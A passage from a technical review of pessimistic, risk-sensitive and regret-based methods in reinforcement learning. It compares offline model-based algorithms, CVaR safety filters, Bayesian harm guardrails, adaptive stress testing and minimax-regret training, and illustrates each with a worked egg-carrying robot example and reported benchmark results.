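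Chen and colleagues tested the finished policies with and without random noise in the robots' movements. The noise was equal to 5% of each change in state. The scores are averages over nine D4RL logs.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL's caution lowered its score only slightly in undisturbed conditions, to about three points below MOBILE's, and under noise it scored eight points higher than MOBILE. RAMBO's result shows that training against an adversary does not by itself make a policy robust. When Chen and colleagues replaced their update with simple alternation in a test on one log, it scored lowest of the three variants. Anticipating the model's response helped only a little unless the policy's update also took account of the adjustable weight.

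Another test used three tasks in which a controller steers the plasma in a simulated fusion reactor. ROMBRL had the lowest average tracking error, at 47.1, compared with 68.3 for CQL and 167.6 for RAMBO. The simulator is itself a set of learned models, so these errors were measured on predicted outcomes rather than on a real reactor.

### Learning without deliberate pessimism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) questions whether offline learning needs a pessimistic term at all. They start with a choice between two slot machines. The logged data cover only one, which pays out half the time. Their networks' predictions differed about ten times as much for the unseen machine, so a large enough uncertainty penalty makes the agent play the familiar one forever.

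Their alternative averages over the models that fit the log, instead of taking the worst:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m \mid D)}\big[V^{\pi}_m\big].$$

The policy can use what it has observed so far, so the agent can try the unseen machine before settling on one. Suppose it uses the first ten of 100 plays to try that machine and then picks the better one. If the unseen machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent earns about 90 instead of the 50 it would get from the known machine. If the unseen machine pays out only 10% of the time, the agent earns about 46. A worst-case learner avoids this loss of 4 by giving up the possible gain of 40.

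Without a pessimistic term, something else has to keep value estimates from growing too large, and Ni and colleagues use long rollouts. The value estimate after $H$ imagined steps is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j r_{j+1} + \gamma^H Q(h_H, a_H),$$

where $h_H$ is the history up to that point. The last term is a learned guess, and it is the part most prone to overestimation. RAMBO and ROMI use rollouts of two or five steps for locomotion. At a discount factor of 0.99, 95% of any error in the guess remains after five steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512.

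The model's errors build up more over longer rollouts, so Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, ends a rollout when its networks disagree too much. This uses uncertainty without lowering the reward, so an unfamiliar action is not marked as bad. The safeguard still depends on disagreement being a good guide to error. That is more likely in the standard locomotion tasks than in Berger and colleagues' latent rollouts, because the locomotion tasks use physical coordinates.

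On 33 logs from D4RL and NeoRL, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set the best known score on seven. Its rollouts routinely ran for 64 to 512 steps, and versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. It did best with low-quality logs, and with medium-quality logs that covered a moderate range of situations. Good actions are most likely to be missing from such logs, so there is more to gain by trying something else than when the log already contains excellent behaviour.

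These results show that strong offline learning is possible without an adversary or a penalty, but they do not show whether a robot that can break things should do without both. An agent that makes a wrong try at a slot machine loses one payout and can play again, whereas a robot that tests an unrecorded way of tilting the spatula may lose the egg on the first attempt. NEUBAY maximises average reward, so it can favour a policy that occasionally fails if the gains elsewhere are large enough, and its benchmark scores do not show failures separately.

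## Alternatives to the strict worst case

Some objectives fall between NEUBAY's average and the strict worst case. They give extra weight to bad outcomes without depending only on the very worst one. These objectives can rank actions differently from one another, even when there are only two actions to choose from.

### One choice, several objectives

Suppose a robot can either carry an egg to a plate or wait, and its model allows three worlds. Carrying works well in the normal world and fairly well in the slippery one, and both worlds occur in practice. In the spurious world, the egg leaps off a level spatula and ruins expensive equipment. This can't happen, but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000.

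| World | Probability | Payoff of carrying | Payoff of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 10 | 1 |
| Slippery | 0.0999 | 4 | 1 |
| Spurious | 0.0001 | −100 | 0 |

Maximin is the strict worst-case rule stated for payoffs instead of costs. It picks the action whose lowest possible payoff is highest. The next table compares it with four other rules.

| Objective | Carrying | Waiting | Choice |
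|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 9.39 | 1.00 | carry |
| Lowest payoff (maximin) | −100 | 0 | wait |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 3.90 | 1.00 | carry |
| Lowest payoff, ignoring worlds below probability 0.001 | 4 | 1 | carry |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 100 | 9 | wait |

Maximin would still wait if the spurious world had a probability of one in a billion, because it doesn't use probabilities. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives this as the main difference between robust and risk-sensitive methods. A robust planner needs only a list of possible outcomes, while a risk-sensitive planner also needs their probabilities, which allow it to accept a small chance of a bad outcome.

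### The mean of the worst tenth

The mean of the worst share $\beta$ of outcomes is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(X) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^\beta F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Here $F^{-1}(u)$ is the payoff that a share $u$ of outcomes fall at or below. At $\beta = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. For carrying, the worst 10% of outcomes come from the slippery and spurious worlds, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the result is $(0.0999 \times 4 - 0.0001 \times 100)/0.1 = 3.896$.

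CVaR is also a worst case with a limited adversary. If world $i$ has probability $p_i$ and payoff $x_i$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(X) = \min_{q}\Big\{\sum_i q_i x_i \;:\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\beta},\;\; \sum_i q_i = 1\Big\}.$$

The adversary may choose new probabilities $q_i$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ each can be at most ten times the original. It raises the probability of the spurious world to 0.001 and that of the slippery one to 0.999, which again gives 3.896.

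A KL limit restrains the adversary much less than CVaR does on rare events. Multiplying probabilities by at most ten never produces a KL divergence above $\log 10$, or about 2.3. But an adversary with a KL limit of 2.3 could raise the spurious world's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.32, and the robot would wait. KL divergence is an average, so the adversary can greatly increase the probability of one unlikely outcome as long as that outcome ends up with only part of the total probability. CVaR limits the increase in each outcome's probability separately.

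Like a KL limit, CVaR works only if the model assigns impossible events a low probability. If the spurious world had a probability above about 0.3%, with the slippery world making up the rest of the 10%, the mean of the worst tenth would favour waiting. A stricter level, such as $\beta = 0.001$, also favours waiting, which scores 0.9 while carrying scores −6.4.

Payoffs outside the tail don't affect CVaR, so carrying would still score 3.9 if its payoff in the normal world were 5 instead of 10. Rigter shows that several policies can share the best possible CVaR in a Markov decision process, and proposes choosing the one with the highest average payoff among them.

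In a plan of many steps, the effect of CVaR depends on whether the planner applies it at each step or once to the outcome of the whole plan. Suppose the car's steering flips 20% of the time. The worst 10% of outcomes at any one step then consists entirely of flips, so a planner that applies CVaR at each step assumes a flip every time, exactly like the strict worst case. If the planner instead applies CVaR once to the whole plan, the adversary can multiply the probability of any sequence of flips by at most ten, which raises the chance of ten flips in a row from one in 10 million to one in a million. The planner then has to track how much of that factor the adversary has used, much as it would count the remaining flips in a budget.

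### CVaR and worst-of-ten in practice

Seo and Bajcsy built safety filters that apply CVaR at every step. They trained a network to estimate the distribution of safety values from sampled next states, then used the mean of the worst part of that distribution. They tested four CVaR levels on the simulated car.

| Share averaged | False alarms, steering flip | Missed dangers, steering flip | Crashes, steering flip | False alarms, position push | Missed dangers, position push | Crashes, position push |
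|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Worst 10% | 1.2% | 11.8% | 6.1% | 1.8% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| Worst 20% | 1.0% | 13.5% | 6.2% | 1.1% | 13.5% | 13.4% |
| Worst 50% | 0.7% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 19.7% |

None of these filters was over-pessimistic on the car. The 5% filter was nearly as accurate as LUCID under the position push, but four times as many of its drives ended in a crash as LUCID's.

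The objectives alone can't explain all of the results, so some must come from how the networks learned. An exact mean of the worst half can never be less cautious than the ordinary mean, but under the steering flip, the 50% filter missed more dangers than the nominal filter, which missed 13.0%.

The comparison with worst-of-ten is also the wrong way round. Keeping the worst of $N$ random draws gives, on average,

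$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(X_1,\ldots,X_N)\big] = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,N(1-u)^{N-1}\,du.$$

The weight $N(1-u)^{N-1}$ is at most $N$, so the worst of ten is on average at least as high as the mean of the worst 10%. In the egg example, carrying scores 6.0 under worst-of-ten and 3.9 under CVaR. But on the car, worst-of-ten raised five to nine times as many false alarms as the 10% CVaR filter, perhaps because taking a minimum selects errors in the learned safety value that averaging over a tail smooths out.

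In the block-pouring simulation, the 10% CVaR filter became far too cautious.

| Physics | Task policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | DreamerV3 | Worst of ten | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Varied | DreamerV3 | CVaR, 10% | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Varied | Diffusion | Worst of ten | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Varied | Diffusion | CVaR, 10% | 13% | 19% | 68% |
| Fixed | DreamerV3 | Worst of ten | 34% | 54% | 12% |
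| Fixed | DreamerV3 | CVaR, 10% | 0% | 34% | 66% |
| Fixed | Diffusion | Worst of ten | 28% | 66% | 6% |
| Fixed | Diffusion | CVaR, 10% | 0% | 19% | 81% |

With fixed physics and no filter, the two policies succeeded in 43% and 47% of runs. With the CVaR filter, the robot never poured the block, even though fixing the physics had removed the random friction that justified caution. Seo and Bajcsy attribute this to the extreme tail of a high-dimensional prediction, which can include implausible states even when a program only samples and no adversary searches for the worst case.

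Excessive pessimism may not fully explain the CVaR filter's poor performance. The learned safety value fell slightly on average after the filter intervened, so its fallback actions were also poor. Seo and Bajcsy tested only the 10% level on the blocks, and a milder level might have done better. When they replayed recorded actions under varied physics, the success rate was 30% and the failure rate 31% with the same filter, compared with 33% and 47% without a filter.

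A filter that used the worst of ten sampled outcomes raised the diffusion policy's failure rate from 51% to 66% with fixed physics. Ten samples have only about a 10% chance of including an outcome whose probability is 1%, so the filter can miss real dangers while interrupting a policy that was doing well.

### Keeping only plausible hypotheses

CVaR treats the three worlds as random outcomes. They may instead be hypotheses about one fixed fact, such as how slippery the spatula is, and observations can then support or refute them. By Bayes' rule, each hypothesis's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true.

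Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its world models by posterior weight. It keeps models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds a share $b$, and then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_b}\; V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $\mathcal{M}_b$ is the set of models it kept and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$. In the egg example, a share of 95% keeps the normal and slippery worlds, so the robot carries. The spurious world enters only when $b$ reaches 99.99%. A share of 85% would drop the slippery world too and leave no protection against it.

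One model has to account for the whole plan, which prevents the inconsistent worst cases of step-wise planning but gives up its computational shortcut.

Cohen and Hutter use the pessimism to prevent disasters that nobody has described in advance. For any event $E$ that has never happened, their model class includes a copy of the true world, $\mu_E$, in which reward is zero forever once $E$ occurs. Until then the copy predicts exactly what the true world predicts, so no observation can count against it. If $b$ is high enough, the copy stays in the set and the agent avoids $E$. With $w(\mu_E)$ as the copy's prior weight, the agent never causes $E$ for the first time with probability at least

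$$1 - \frac{1-b}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

If the copy's prior weight is 0.001, a share of 99.999% gives a guarantee of 99%, but a share of 99% gives none.

The guarantee therefore depends on keeping hypotheses that are almost all false. One might be that all reward ends the first time the agent tilts a spatula beyond 20 degrees. Without help, the agent would never tilt it that far, so it would never serve an egg.

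Cohen and Hutter solve this by letting a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe, sometimes choose the action instead. The agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors. It hands over if the mentor's value under those models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Once the mentor has tilted the spatula and rewards continue, the agent has evidence that refutes the false hypothesis.

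Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, while the chance of handing control to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also earn more than the mentor. For example, if heads pays 1, tails pays 0.5 and the mentor flips a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But the proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and they don't establish how long learning takes. Cohen and Hutter also offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

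### How low to set the bar

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply a similar idea to a guardrail, which rejects an action if its estimated harm is too high. Rank the hypotheses from most to least probable, with posterior weights $P_1 \ge P_2 \ge \ldots$. The guardrail keeps hypothesis $n$ if

$$P_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P_m,$$

and it uses the highest probability of harm that any remaining hypothesis predicts. For the three worlds the ratios are 1, 0.0999 and 0.0001, so setting $\alpha$ to 0.001 removes only the spurious one.

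If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail never underestimates the harm. When there are many hypotheses, $\alpha$ may have to be very small. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and $\delta = 0.1$, it has to be below about 0.0001, which lets in many wrong hypotheses.

Bengio and colleagues tested this with a slot machine that can explode. It has ten arms, each with ten features that are either on or off. A hidden list marks which features count, and pulling an arm gives a reward equal to the number of those features it has on, plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Each episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and the guardrail has to infer the hidden list from the rewards so far. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

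The guardrail was least useful when $\alpha$ was close to zero, where its guarantee was strongest. It rejected almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare, even when it was set to accept a fairly high risk. When $\alpha$ was close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the harm over all hypotheses, and neither method was consistently better.

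Some of the reward was lost to justified caution, because the best arms were also the most likely to explode. A guardrail with access to the hidden list is a fairer standard. It almost eliminated explosions when the accepted risk per pull was small enough, but allowed many when that risk was 10%. A 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

A simpler rule picks the hypothesis whose posterior weight times predicted harm is largest. It needs no $\alpha$, and with enough independent observations its prediction is at least as high as the true risk. In the test, where each pull depended on earlier results, it was about as overcautious as the version with a low $\alpha$.

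Bengio and colleagues list how to limit overcaution as an open problem. Some simple hypotheses, such as Cohen and Hutter's copies, fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor as a possible remedy.

### Looking for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches a simulator for the most likely way that a finished controller can fail. A learning program chooses the disturbances $d_t$ and solves

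$$\max_{d_1,\ldots,d_T}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(d_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}.$$

In practice the program earns the log-probability of each disturbance and pays a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

Suppose the car would crash after either three steering flips in ten steps or ten in a row. At a flip rate of 0.2 per step, a particular sequence with three flips is about 16,000 times as likely as the one with ten, so a search for the most likely failure returns the sequence with three. An engineer can then decide whether that failure is likely enough to matter. A strict worst-case search could return either sequence, because it ignores how likely each one is.

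The method needs the probabilities of the disturbances, which a designer can specify for a simulated car but not for an egg on an oily spatula. It can use a world model's probabilities instead, but these contain errors.

The probability of a single sequence is also a poor measure of risk. Over 40 steps, even the most likely sequence, with no flips, has a probability of only 0.013%, so a fixed threshold of 0.1% would exclude every sequence. If the tester instead keeps every sequence at least one thousandth as likely as that one, the limit is four flips, because each flip divides the likelihood by four. But 92% of real drives have more than four. Pushing a video model's noise towards zero because the density is highest there is the same mistake. A search can find the kind of failure worth checking, but estimating its probability requires adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that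 lead to it.

A planner could instead subtract a likelihood term from each payoff, so that the adversary minimises $x_i - \lambda \log p_i$ over worlds. A larger $\lambda$ penalises unlikely worlds more heavily. In the egg example, the robot carries once $\lambda$ exceeds about 11. But the slippery world never determines the score for carrying, because the spurious world determines it when $\lambda$ is below about 12 and the normal world determines it above that. The loss of 100 is so large that any penalty strong enough to cancel it also cancels the real danger.

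### Judging a plan by its regret

A planner can also aim directly for low regret, the shortfall from the best decision in hindsight. A minimax-regret planner chooses the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\theta}\; \Big[\, U_\theta(\pi^{*}_{\theta}) - U_\theta(\pi) \,\Big],$$

where $\theta$ is a world, $U_\theta$ the expected payoff in it, and $\pi^{*}_{\theta}$ the best policy for that world. This requires no probabilities. In the egg example, waiting has a regret of 9 in the normal world, and carrying has a regret of 100 in the spurious one, so the robot waits. If it may choose at random, it carries about 8% of the time.

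Now suppose the equipment is ruined in the spurious world whatever the robot does, so both actions score −100 there. Maximin ranks them equally. Minimising regret favours carrying, which is better in the other two worlds. The spurious world doesn't affect this choice, because both actions score the same there and so have zero regret.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) use this property to train agents. In one test, an adversary places the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point in a maze. An adversary that tries to minimise the agent's reward can wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from a maze it can't solve.

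The PAIRED method adds a second agent that plays the same mazes. The adversary maximises the second agent's reward minus the first agent's, which estimates the first agent's regret. Both agents get zero reward in an unsolvable maze, so the adversary does too. The adversary does best with mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet, and these become harder as the first agent improves.

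Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on human-designed mazes. On one, Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after minimax training and none after training on random mazes. On another, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. The samples were small, with five training runs per method and ten trials each, but the ordering was the same on all the harder mazes.

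A similar effect occurred with Hopper, the one-legged robot. The adversary applied extra torque to the joints, and its strength increased over 300 rounds of training until it matched the robot's. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The regret-based adversary kept the task possible, and the resulting policy performed better under changes in mass and friction.

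Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret succeeds under certain conditions. Suppose every payoff counts as a success or a failure, and payoffs within each group differ by less than the gap between the groups. If some policy succeeds in every world where success is possible, minimax regret chooses such a policy. Maximin may not choose one. For example, if one action always yields 0 and another yields either 100 or −1, maximin selects the action that yields 0.

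The egg example doesn't meet these conditions, because the penalty is small for failing to serve the egg and 100 for ruining the equipment. Many robots face a similar imbalance, since doing nothing is usually a much milder failure than breaking something. If the adversary makes the egg leap only in plans that move the spatula, waiting remains safe, so the false failure gives those plans a large regret. Using regret therefore helps against impossible failures that no action avoids, such as a block that falls whatever the arm does, but not against those that affect only useful actions.

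Impossible successes can also mislead a minimax-regret planner. If the spurious world is replaced with one in which waiting yields 200 and carrying yields 10, a maximin planner carries, because the worst payoff from carrying is 4. A minimax-regret planner waits, because carrying yields 190 less than waiting in a world that could never occur.

Regret is hard to compute because the best payoff in each world is hard to find. PAIRED approximates that payoff with a second agent, so a weak second agent makes the regret look too small. Rigter's thesis includes a method for planning with a set of candidate Markov decision processes. An earlier version described the method as exact under certain assumptions, but he later corrected this to say it is approximate.

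### When some regret can't be removed

Regret can also direct training towards worlds where the agent has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, with a reward of 1 for finding it and −1 for choosing the wrong side. The agent can only guess, so its average reward is 0 and its regret is 1. Ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so their regret can't exceed that. The adversary therefore keeps presenting the T-shaped mazes, and the agent gets almost no practice on mazes it could learn to solve.

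The opaque bottle is a similar case, because no policy that uses only camera images can make the best choice for both a full bottle and an empty one.

Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in stages. They first find a minimax-regret policy and the worlds where its regret is highest. Then they fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that could arise in those worlds and minimise the largest regret over the remaining ones, repeating this until no worlds are left. Each stage keeps the highest regret as low as before and never raises the largest regret among the remaining worlds.

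In one test, an agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64. Some versions showed it the answer, while others hid the answer and had stakes ten times as high. Ordinary regret-based training concentrated on the hidden-answer versions, and the agent guessed even when the answer was visible. With the staged method, the agent always chose correctly when the answer was visible and guessed only when it was hidden.

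They also trained four simulated robots to walk, while letting the adversary replace the walking task with an unrelated guessing game.

| Training objective | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| Minimax regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Staged minimax regret | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Minimax regret without staging did no better than the strict worst case in these tests. Beukman and colleagues designed the tests to contain regret that can't be removed, and say such regret has caused little trouble in earlier benchmarks. Their method also requires knowing the best achievable reward in every world and which observations could arise in which worlds. This information is available in small simulations but would be hard to get for a robot with cameras.

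Staging would not make the robot in the egg example carry the egg. The spurious world looks the same as the normal one until the egg leaps, so the robot must make the same first-stage choice in both. It would carry the egg more often only if it could observe something beforehand that ruled out the spurious world, or if the planner removed that world from the set.
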